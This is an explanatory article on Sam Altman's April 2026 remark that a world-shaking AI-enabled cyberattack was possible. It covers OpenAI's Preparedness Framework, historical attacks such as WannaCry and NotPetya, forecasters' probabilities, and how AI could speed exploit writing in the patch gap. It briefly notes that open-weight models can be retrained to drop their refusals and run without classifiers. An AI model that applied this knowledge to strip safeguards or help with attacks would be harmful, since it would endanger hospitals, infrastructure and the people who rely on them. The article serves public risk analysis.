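# Sam Altman's April 2026 warning of a world-shaking AI-enabled cyberattack

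## What Altman said in April 2026

On 6 April 2026 the news outlet Axios published an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, by its co-founder Mike Allen. Allen suggested that a "world-shaking" cyberattack could well happen that year, and Altman answered that this was "totally possible". Altman also said that terrorists' use of AI to create pathogens either had stopped being a theoretical danger or soon would. Much of the interview was about a paper of policy proposals that OpenAI released the same day.

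A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or steal from computer systems. Some attackers trick people into giving up their passwords, while others rely on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is working code or a method that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. Defenders have most to fear from zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers start using before a patch exists. The AI systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. They increasingly work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser.

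### The exchange

The video of the interview, Axios' *OpenAI’s warning*, lasts 22 minutes, and the remarks on cyberattacks and pathogens fall within the first nine. When Altman said that OpenAI's next generation of models would be a very significant step forward, Allen asked what that meant and was the first to bring up cyberattacks, mentioning "a lot of fears about the cyber attack ramifications". Altman began with the benefits. He said that current models helped scientists make small discoveries, and that he expected some scientists to report the most important discovery of their decade or career with the next ones. He added that programmers who now called themselves two or three times as productive might soon do the work of a whole team.

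Then he turned to what he called the scary side. He named cybersecurity and biology as the main areas of danger that OpenAI tracks, and began to name a third but stopped. "I suspect in the next year," he said, "we will see significant threats we have to mitigate", referring to threats "from cyber". He said the models were already quite capable and would become much more so. He had not yet mentioned a single catastrophic attack.

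He spent longer on biology, which he said OpenAI had been talking about a lot. In June 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, the company warned that its next models could significantly raise the risk of biological weapons, even in the hands of people with no scientific background. Altman said in the interview that models will become very good at helping people do advanced biology, which will lead to cures for a number of diseases, and that someone will try to misuse them. For now, he said, the frontier models belong to "pretty responsible companies", which can limit misuse through their safeguards. He mentioned aligning a model, which means training it to behave as its makers intend, and running classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

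Those protections work only while the company controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download it, retrain it to drop its refusals, and run it without a classifier. Altman, who used the looser and more common term "open source", said the world was not far from having "incredibly capable" models of this kind that were very good at biology. Society would then have to be "resilient to terrorist groups using these models to try to create novel pathogens", he said. He called that need "no longer a theoretical thing", then corrected himself: "or it's not going to be for much longer". He concluded that safety in a world of powerful AI "cannot be done by the companies alone" and also requires resilience, his word for society's ability to withstand misuse that the makers of models cannot prevent.

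Allen then returned to the earlier remark about cyber. He said that he and Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, had heard a lot from the AI companies that "there could well be a world-shaking cyber attack this year", and added, "It sounds like you agree with that." Altman replied, "I think that's totally possible. Yes." He said that avoiding such an attack would take "a tremendous amount of work" and that making one AI model safe would not be enough. Cybersecurity companies, the major platforms, governments and the people who maintain the open-source software they rely on would all have to use AI to secure their systems quickly. He mentioned OpenAI's Trusted Access Program as one contribution. OpenAI says its work in this area aims to get defensive tools to trusted users across society.

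A little later Allen asked which gap needed closing fast, "like this year". Altman named cybersecurity, and biosecurity after it.

Altman made one forecast of his own and agreed that one of Allen's was possible. His own was that significant threats would need mitigating. He hedged it with "I suspect", gave no scale, and set a period that ran to about April 2027. The forecast of a world-shaking attack was in Allen's words, and its period ended on 31 December 2026. Taken literally, calling it possible commits Altman to very little, because the word covers both a chance of one in two and a chance of one in two hundred, and a year without such an attack would refute neither. But he also called for a tremendous amount of work to avert it and put cybersecurity first among the year's gaps, which suggests he thought the chance high enough to justify a large effort, though he did not say how high.

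In their written account for *Axios AM*, Allen and VandeHei (2026) quoted Altman's two cyber remarks accurately but reversed their order and put them side by side. They wrote that officials feared a world-shaking attack that year, then quoted Altman's "I think that's totally possible", followed immediately by his sentence about significant threats. This makes his forecast of significant threats look like an elaboration of the possibility, though he made it before Allen mentioned a world-shaking attack. They also attributed the fear to "top tech, business and government officials", a wider and more disinterested-sounding group than the AI companies Allen cites in the video.

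### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

When Altman spoke of the areas that OpenAI tracks, he was referring to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what safeguards it must have in place before it releases a model that has them. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The last is presumably the one Altman began to name.

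The framework concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An ability qualifies for tracking if OpenAI can measure it and identify a plausible path from it to such harm. The harm must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

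Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice | The model finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
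| Biology and chemistry | The model gives real help to a novice, someone with basic technical training, in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |

A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical needs them while still in development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

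On this scale, Altman's remark about pathogens is more alarming than it sounds. If a model helps a group make a *known* pathogen, that falls under High. Altman spoke of *novel* pathogens, which OpenAI places under Critical, and even that level describes a model helping an expert. He did not say whether he had this distinction in mind.

The framework also shows why he kept returning to resilience. It binds only OpenAI, so it offers no protection against another developer's open-weight model. In August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, less than five months after the interview, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed one of the company's models at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time.

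### Where Allen's question came from

On 29 March, eight days before the interview appeared, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, was privately warning senior US government officials that its unreleased model, Mythos, made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. VandeHei had also told readers of his newsletter for chief executives that a source briefed on the coming models thought a large-scale attack could hit that year. Fortune had obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post in which the company called Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and said it expected a wave of models that would outpace defenders.

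When Allen said "something that Jim and I have heard a lot", he was therefore summarizing his own outlet's recent reporting. AI companies had told Axios that a very large attack might come in 2026, Axios asked the head of an AI company about this, and his agreement became news. Anthropic's warning, Axios's report and Altman's answer are not three separate pieces of evidence. Altman did have some knowledge of his own, because he had seen OpenAI's unreleased models, but he offered no test result or incident to support his answer, and Allen did not ask for one.

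The other part of the context was OpenAI's 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", in which the company defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. Most of the proposals are economic. Allen and VandeHei picked out a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth, taxes related to automated labour, and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. OpenAI offered these as a starting point for discussion. In the post introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it invited comments and promised research grants for work on such ideas. Altman told Allen that even "agenda" was too strong a word for the proposals.

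Misuse takes up a smaller part of the paper. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "some systems may be misused for cyber or biological harm". *Welcome to the Machine*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's attack on AI regulation, opens with another passage, in which OpenAI listed misuse in cybersecurity and biology among the serious risks of the move towards superintelligence and warned that people would be harmed "without effective mitigation". Neither passage gives a date or scale for the harm. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, by hybridhorizons, lists the paper's remedies, including incident reporting, audits, monitoring of models after release, and plans for containing a dangerous model that has got loose. These fit Altman's argument about resilience well enough, but the idea of a world-shaking attack in 2026 came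 from the interview.

### How other outlets reported it

Within days, Gülen (2026) reported the warning for the technology site Dataconomy in stronger terms than Altman had used. The headline, *Sam Altman warns of imminent “world-shaking” cyberattack risk*, changed "possible" to "imminent", and the text changed "this year" to "within the next 12 months". Gülen also attributed to Altman the claim that open-source models could enable catastrophic cyberattacks, although Altman's point about open-source models in the interview concerned biology. Two of the quotations also left out qualifications. The one on significant threats omitted "I suspect", and the one on pathogens ended at "no longer a theoretical thing", omitting the correction that followed.

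The News International's *World-shaking cyberattack could hit in 2026, Sam Altman issues dire warning* kept "could" but changed what Allen said. It has Allen asking Altman directly whether a catastrophic event is realistic in the next 12 months. Allen had actually reported other people's opinion about the current year and invited Altman to agree. The longer period probably came from combining Altman's "in the next year" with Allen's "this year", an easy mistake for anyone working from the Axios column. The change matters for judging the warning because it moves the deadline from the end of December 2026 to April 2027.

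The strongest version of the warning appeared in *Hack Attack*, an article in the Substack newsletter Thewinepress. Its headline included the word "imminent", and the article said a massive attack was "highly likely to occur later this year, that is according to" Altman. A few lines further down, the article includes a transcript of the exchange, which matches the video on every important word and shows that he did not say this. LatestLY's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could Trigger ‘World-Shaking Cyberattack’ This Year* was much closer to the original. It kept both "could" and "this year", and its only error was to attribute the phrase "world-shaking" to Altman.

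### The objection from self-interest

Altman sells the technology he was warning about, as Allen and VandeHei pointed out. They wrote that he had "every reason to hype the technology to raise more money at higher valuations". They thought he also wanted to appear as the thoughtful architect of a plan to protect people from it, and they called the policy paper as much corporate strategy as policy. Axios disclosed at the foot of the column that it has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI. Under the agreement, OpenAI has access to part of Axios's archive, helps fund its expansion into several cities and provides it with some AI tools. Axios states that it keeps its editorial independence. The agreement has no bearing on whether Altman was right, but it is a reason to notice that Allen did not follow up on "totally possible" by asking how likely it was or what he based that on.

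Other criticism that week was about the policy paper, so it is not evidence of scepticism about the cyber warning. Goldman (2026) collected several critics' responses for Fortune in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed the ideas on audits and incident reporting, but pointed to a political action committee with ties to OpenAI executives that had campaigned against a politician who backed similar rules. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment dismissed the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Goldman also noted that The New Yorker had published an 18-month investigation the same day that raised questions about Altman's trustworthiness,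 including on AI safety. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, linked the paper to growing competition and a coming stock market flotation, and The New Republic read it as a bid for Democrats' favour before the midterm elections.

These critics could have taken their objection further, because the content of Altman's argument also suits OpenAI. If safety is a job for society as a whole, part of the cost and blame shifts from model makers to everyone else, and defenders will need AI tools like those OpenAI provides. If the gravest danger comes from open-weight models, it comes largely from products that compete with OpenAI's paid ones.

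All of this is a reason to give Altman's word less weight, but it doesn't make the warning false. Velasco made a similar point about the policy paper, saying that OpenAI's interest was no reason to dismiss it. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* acknowledged the suspicion of self-interest and still urged readers to take the proposals seriously. Altman also has an incentive not to give such warnings, because saying that products like his could contribute to a catastrophe within months gives regulators an argument for restricting them. He also told Allen that OpenAI had sometimes been wrong about what was coming and would be wrong again.

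Anthropic's similar warning cannot settle the question, because Anthropic sells the same kind of product. The evidence has to come from attacks that have happened, from tests of what the models can do, and from people who gain nothing from the answer. It also has to be measured against a threshold, and neither Allen nor Altman said how large an attack would have to be to count as world-shaking.

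## What would count as a world-shaking attack, and how likely forecasters thought one

The most practical threshold for a world-shaking attack comes from the damage done by the worst cyberattacks on record, though none of those described here owed its scale to AI.

### The worst attacks so far

Two of the costliest cyberattacks came within seven weeks of each other in 2017, and both used an exploit from the same leak. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed the exploit, EternalBlue, for a vulnerability in Windows, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it with other NSA tools in April 2017.

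On 12 May a worm that used the exploit, WannaCry, began to spread. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and this one carried ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. According to figures cited by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, it disrupted at least 34% of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and related services, and led them to cancel more than 19,000 appointments. In five areas patients had to travel further for emergency care.

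WannaCry could have been much worse. The worm checked whether a certain gibberish web address worked before it encrypted anything, and stopped if it did. About seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered the address for a small fee, which prevented most of the remaining damage. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, attribute the attack to North Korea and put the total loss at between $1 billion and $4 billion. They have little confidence in that figure because they had to extrapolate it from the costs of NotPetya and of the English health service.

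NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware, but it wiped disks, and paying the ransom did not bring the data back. The United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, 2020). About three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, the intended target, but the worm also spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. It reached the shipping company Maersk through one computer in Ukraine. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month.

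An FBI official put the worldwide damage at $10 billion across 300 victims, Ward reported for the Pittsburgh news site TribLive. The best academic estimate, by Crosignani and colleagues, is $9.1 billion, made up of $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies that the worm hit directly and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among the companies that depended on them. This total understates the damage by leaving out Ukrainian companies but overstates it by ignoring sales that rivals picked up. Halstead and Righetti also tried a cruder method, starting from the Ukrainian finance minister's estimate of his country's losses, and got only $2.6 billion. They concluded that the damage was on the order of $10 billion.

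Two later attacks needed no NSA exploit. In one of them, in May 2021, the criminal group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, apparently with an employee's leaked password. The pipeline network was down for nearly a week, according to S&P Global's *DOJ recovers majority of Bitcoin ransom from Colonial Pipeline hack* (2021). The network supplied roughly 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the law firm Kramer Levin says the results included shortages, price spikes and a state of emergency in 17 states. The government recovered most of the $4.4 million ransom, according to Strohm and Sebenius's *U.S. recovered majority of ransom paid in Colonial Pipeline hack* (2021).

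Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between American pharmacies, hospitals and insurers. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate that on 12 February 2024 criminals used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they encrypted the company's systems. UnitedHealth cut off Change's data centres, which kept the attack from spreading but also stopped Change's services, and Witty decided to pay the ransom. Pharmacies could process claims again within about two weeks, but on 1 May payments were still at 86% of their earlier level.

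In an American Hospital Association survey of about 1,000 hospitals (AHA, 2024), 94% reported financial effects from the Change Healthcare attack and 74% reported effects on patient care. The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024 (Becker's Hospital Review, *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*) and exposed the data of 192.7 million people, according to the final count (PYMNTS, *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*). It probably cost more than WannaCry, and nearly all of the harm was in one country.

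The widest disruption of the period was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. WannaCry and NotPetya together infected roughly a ninth as many. Airlines around the world cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. But the update destroyed no data, and CrowdStrike, unlike an attacker, tried to help its customers recover.

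### Two tests

For judging Altman's warning, an attack counts as world-shaking if it was deliberate and disrupted essential services or caused losses across several countries on the scale of the worst past attacks. WannaCry qualifies because of the services it disrupted, and NotPetya because it caused around $10 billion in losses. The definition excludes the CrowdStrike outage, which was unintentional, and the attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare, which mostly harmed the United States.

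The Change Healthcare attack doesn't count, despite the harm it did to American hospitals, because Allen's phrase was "world-shaking", which has to mean more than a very bad national incident. A much larger attack on one big economy would still count, since the losses would spread abroad through trade and finance.

The bar is low in one respect, which makes Altman's warning easier to bear out. Even NotPetya's losses were at most a tenth of OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm. Someone who takes "world-shaking" to mean worse than anything yet seen will want a higher bar and will think such an attack less likely.

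The other test is whether the attack was AI-enabled, meaning that it would not have reached its scale or speed without AI. Criminals already use chatbots to write emails and code, and we learn little about AI from an attack that would have gone much the same way without it. For an attack like WannaCry to pass, AI would have to supply the kind of exploit that the attackers got from the NSA leak in 2017. An attack like the one on Change Healthcare can happen without AI, because it needs only a stolen password and a badly protected portal.

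AI's role in an attack is much harder to establish than the attack's scale, because it depends on what would have happened without AI, and the evidence may take years to come out. The United States brought charges over NotPetya more than three years after the attack. An attack could also meet only one of the two tests. Allen's sentence did not mention AI, so an attack on the scale of NotPetya carried out without AI before the end of 2026 would make Altman's words true without supporting his reasons for them.

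### How often such attacks have happened

Halstead and Righetti counted two worms since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, that damaged data and caused at least $1 billion in losses. Two in about 16 years gives a chance of roughly 13% a year. Only NotPetya meets a $10 billion threshold, which halves the chance.

Two events in 17 years are too few to estimate the yearly chance precisely. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 35%, and it assumes the events were independent. They weren't, since both worms used the same leaked exploit. One could reasonably count them as a single episode in 2017, with none in the eight years that followed.

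The rate also depends on the starting date. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Counting those years would raise the rate, but it would also add some very poor data. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, damage estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Security has improved a great deal since then, which is one reason to leave those years out. But the count covers only worms, so it misses any other kind of attack that might pass the test.

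The historical record may also understate how bad an attack can get. WannaCry infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours before the researcher stopped the worm. Halstead and Righetti calculated that eight more hours at that pace would have meant 24 million infections, and $210 billion in damage if the cost per infection stayed the same. They think $210 billion is too high, because defenders would have disconnected machines and because cleaning up a hundred times as many computers does not cost a hundred times as much. They judge that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms would have cost on the order of $100 billion.

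In 2019 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published three versions of a similar imagined attack, called Bashe, in which a worm arrives by email, spreads through a company's network and then sends itself to everyone in the victims' address books. In the mildest version it infects 250,000 companies and costs the world economy $85 billion. In the worst it infects 613,000, also deletes backups, and costs $193 billion. Lloyd's called the scenarios unlikely but plausible. They estimate the size of the losses, which helps an insurer check whether it could pay the claims, but they give little indication of how likely such an attack is in any given year.

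### What seven former officials and experts expected

On 24 February 2026, six weeks before the Altman interview, Axios' *What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like* collected the views of seven former senior officials and security experts. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, was the most certain. He said an attack on a scale not yet seen was "assured", but on timing he said, "Maybe one year, five years? We just don't know." He thought Russia was a possible culprit. Hayden was much firmer than Altman that an attack will come but less specific about when, so his view doesn't particularly support 2026.

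Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, expected "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy". She thinks attackers can feed misleading data to the AI systems that companies have put in charge of tasks, so that those systems do the damage while working as designed. Attackers wouldn't need new zero-days to do this. If she is right, people may be slow to notice such an attack because it will blend in with normal operations.

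Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security company Mandiant, expected the big one to hit an industry or a few specific targets, such as a major city's electricity supply. He thought it would not be widespread because no attacker would "burn the resources of the ultimate offense on everything". This is a reasonable argument about a careful state, but both 2017 worms spread far beyond any sensible list of targets. The kind of attack Mandia expected could also black out several American cities and still fail the test of reaching several countries.

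Retired general Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA and US Cyber Command, worried about something closer to what happened in 2017. He described a non-government group losing control of its AI agents, which then attack something poorly protected, such as water or food supply. Whether that would count as deliberate depends on whether the group was already attacking someone. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, was most concerned about hospitals. He thought asking a model to find vulnerable hospitals and take them offline would be a small step from the AI-assisted hacking already on record. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, feared that AI would make leaders overconfident and so more willing to act.

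Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, made the most extreme comparison, likening a possible AI attack to several nuclear bombs that paralyse a country. No recorded cyberattack has come near that scale. In a July 2026 report in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, Matthew van der Merwe defines a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as one that causes a blackout for around 100 million people lasting roughly a week. That would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far.

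None of the seven gave a probability for 2026. Axios had asked them what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, which encourages people to describe an attack rather than question whether one will happen. Their answers are much more useful for understanding what form an attack might take than for judging how likely one is.

### Forecasts with numbers

Several groups of forecasters gave numerical forecasts on related questions, though none answered exactly what Allen asked Altman. Two of the questions appeared on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely...* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked about a disaster that people would attribute to an AI cyberattack. The other, *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal...* (Metaculus, 2025), drew only three forecasters and deserves almost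 no weight. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) drew 67 forecasters. Halstead and Righetti surveyed 17 to 21 security experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) in each round of a study from July 2025 to January 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute conducted a larger survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), in May and June 2026.

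| Asked by | What had to happen | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| dschwarz and will_aldred | An infrastructure disaster in a G20 country, costing over $1 billion and widely attributed to an AI cyberattack | May 2023 to end of 2024 | 1%; it did not happen |
| Metaculus | A large-scale cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important causal role | 2025 | 19% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | An AI-enabled attack, attributed to a state actor, that significantly disrupts critical infrastructure in a G20 country | 19 December 2025 to 30 June 2026 | 4% at the close; it did not happen |
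| Halstead and Righetti | At least one data-damaging worm that causes $10 billion or more in damage | 2026 | Without further AI progress: experts about 12%, superforecasters about 5%. With a large AI advance: 41% and 15% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | To the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |

RAND's question covered attacks far less severe than the one Altman warned of. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could count as significant disruption, and AI-written phishing emails were enough to make an attack AI-enabled. The question was stricter about who the attackers were, excluding criminals with no ties to a state, such as those who attacked Colonial Pipeline. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* puts the crowd's estimate at about 20% in mid-January and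 15% a month later. The shrinking time left for an attack can explain much of the later fall to 4%. By the end of June, nothing had happened that met the question's criteria.

Halstead and Righetti's question is the closest match, because it covers the calendar year 2026 and sets its threshold at NotPetya's level. The lower figures follow from their finding that the large AI advance multiplied the experts' median by 3.5 and the superforecasters' by 3. In that advance, access to frontier AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, write exploits of the kind behind the 2017 worms. The model would be open-weight, with no safeguards.

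As of mid-2026, Halstead and Righetti did not think the world had reached that point, because the most capable models were not available without safeguards. But they thought it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as good as Anthropic's Mythos would change that. If, for illustration, the chance of such an advance taking effect in 2026 were one in five, the experts' medians would combine to about 18% for the year and the superforecasters' to about 7%.

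These figures may be too high. When the same people estimated total damage from worms in 2026 without any AI advance, the median expert's answers implied about $15 billion, compared with roughly $1 billion a year historically. Halstead and Righetti found this implausible. But their question covered only worms, so it left out other attacks, including the kind Mandia expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 62% covers a quarter of a century. Both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of 16% to 18% by 2031, or about 3% or 4% a year. These figures cover every sort of AI disaster, including accidents in infrastructure and military systems, some of which could cause 50 deaths while costing far less than NotPetya.

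Cybercrime can cause large losses even in a year without a world-shaking attack. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the cost of NotPetya. In the same survey, the median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid.

Given the forecasts and the historical record, any estimate from about 5% to 20% is defensible for a world-shaking attack in 2026. The chance of one that was also AI-enabled must be lower. In these surveys, the typical estimate for 2026 was near 50% only among experts who were told to assume the large AI advance.

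### What "totally possible" commits a speaker to

As a claim that such an attack was possible, Altman's answer is compatible with all of those figures. The outcome of a single year can tell us very little about which one he had in mind.

Suppose Altman meant either a 10% or a 50% chance of such an attack within the year. The chance of a year without one would be 0.9 on the lower figure and 0.5 on the higher, so a quiet year is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely on the lower figure. Someone who began the year thinking the two figures equally likely should end a quiet year about 64% confident in the 10% figure, which is far from enough to rule out 50%. Replacing 10% with 0.5% would raise the ratio only to 1.99, and no lower figure could raise it above 2.

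An attack would be more informative, because it is five times as likely at a probability of 50% as at 10% (0.5/0.1 = 5). The same undecided person would then be 83% confident that Altman had meant 50%. Finding out whether he is good at making such warnings would take a series of them, each with a stated probability.

His call for "a tremendous amount of work" also doesn't show how likely he thought an attack was, because even someone who thought it quite unlikely could justify a large effort. A 5% chance of another NotPetya amounts to an expected loss of $500 million, and a 5% chance of a $100 billion attack to $5 billion.

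When Axios published the interview, 269 days remained in 2026. A yearly chance of 13% is equivalent to about 10% over that period. An attack on 2 January 2027 would come too late to fulfil the forecast Altman endorsed, but it would not discredit his concern.

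## Why AI could make a very large attack more likely

The experts in Halstead and Righetti's survey more than tripled their estimate for a $10 billion worm when they were told to assume that AI could write powerful exploits for moderately skilled hackers. The argument for such an increase is roughly as follows. Attackers are short of skilled people, and AI lets them use computing power instead. AI also turns a newly found or newly patched vulnerability into a working exploit faster than most owners install the patch. Open-weight models put these abilities beyond any company's safeguards, and some of the people who get them will be willing to cause enormous damage. Each step can be disputed, and defenders can use the same models.

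### What AI speeds up and what it does not

Specialists usually describe an attack as a series of stages. In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues use a standard list of seven, which amount to finding a way in, spreading, and causing harm. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks and asked which stages take attackers the most time and skill. Their main worry was that AI would make those stages quick and easy. Finding a single zero-day, for example, can take an expert months.

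AI helps attackers a great deal with finding ways to break into a target's systems. An attacker has to research the target and then either deceive someone who works there or exploit a vulnerability, and nearly all of this is reading and writing text or code. The attacker can also do much of the work on their own computers, where the victim cannot see it.

Attackers are easier to detect while they spread through a network. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that an intruder must either use the victim's machines or exchange data with an outside computer, and defenders may notice either. This limits the size of the model an attacker can use there. Even so, Chauvin (2026), in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects AI agents to help malware spread further, because the agents can adapt to differences in how people set up their computers.

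The last stage of an attack varies most. Encrypting or wiping a computer takes no special knowledge of its owner. Stopping a power station takes access to its control equipment and knowledge of that particular plant, and a better exploit may provide neither.

Lohn notes that a campaign stays slow if any part of it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers need 20 days to get into a power company, 10 to spread and 60 to learn how the plant works. If AI makes the first two stages ten times faster, the total falls only from 90 days to 63. An attack with a worm like NotPetya has almost no third stage. The slow stages therefore protect power grids better than they protect the ordinary computers of hospitals and shipping companies.

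### Skilled people and computing power

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the world has far more badly defended organisations than people able to attack them. Many potential hackers take well-paid software jobs instead. An organisation with poor security can go years without being attacked because nobody finds it worth the effort. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. If AI means each extra attack takes little effort, organisations will no longer get much protection from being unattractive targets.

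Chauvin offers a rough measure of the shortage. About 4,000 of the vulnerabilities published in 2025 had the top severity rating, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added about 240 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of those that attackers had used. He attributes most of this seventeenfold gap to attackers' lack of time. The comparison is loose, because the catalogue misses attacks that nobody noticed and some severe vulnerabilities are of little use to criminals. But if lack of time explains even a quarter of the gap, attackers leave hundreds of useful vulnerabilities unexploited every year.

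Criminals have so far benefited less from AI than this would suggest. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels and found little sign that AI was turning novices into hackers. Beginners got more out of ready-made scripts than AI, and they valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. AI mostly helped people who could already program, and it had the largest effect in areas such as fraud and fake social media accounts. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of a fraud forum, found only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000 in the stages where criminals carry out a fraud and collect the money.

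This is good evidence against a sudden wave of amateur hackers, but a very large attack doesn't require one. Hughes and colleagues left out states and serious organised crime, the more likely culprits, and they published in March, before Anthropic announced in April that it was giving selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. They also observe that the criminal underground rarely discovers new kinds of exploit and depends on what researchers, companies and governments produce. Even WannaCry's makers relied on the leaked NSA exploit. A model that can write such exploits would most help groups with some skill but few people.

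The unreliability of AI agents may not hold attackers back for long. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) compares the agents with phishing kits, packages for running email scams, which worked poorly at first but still made money at scale.

### Patches that help attackers

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also reveals where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes attackers working in the "patch gap", the time between a patch's release and its installation. A skilled person can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what its maker fixed. Turning that knowledge into a working exploit has often taken days or weeks, according to *CyberBinGym* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview produced 16 exploits for such flaws in Firefox and Windows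 within hours, SecurityWeek reported.

System owners have been getting slower to patch vulnerabilities. The median time to patch one fully rose from 32 days to 43 in Verizon's annual study of data breaches, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). WannaCry struck about two months after Microsoft had released a patch. Murphy and Stone recount that in the same year the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical vulnerability in March and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax did not notice for 76 days.

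AI can write both exploits and patches, but Murphy and Stone point out that writing patches is seldom what causes the delay. Software makers fix 96.9% of the zero-days reported by Google's Project Zero within its deadline, by that team's own count. Installing the fixes takes longer. A security official told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that in some American towns and school districts, the person in charge of IT may also be the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson. After the 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, some makers of industrial equipment and network devices took weeks to send out a simple fix, and others had gone out of business and never did.

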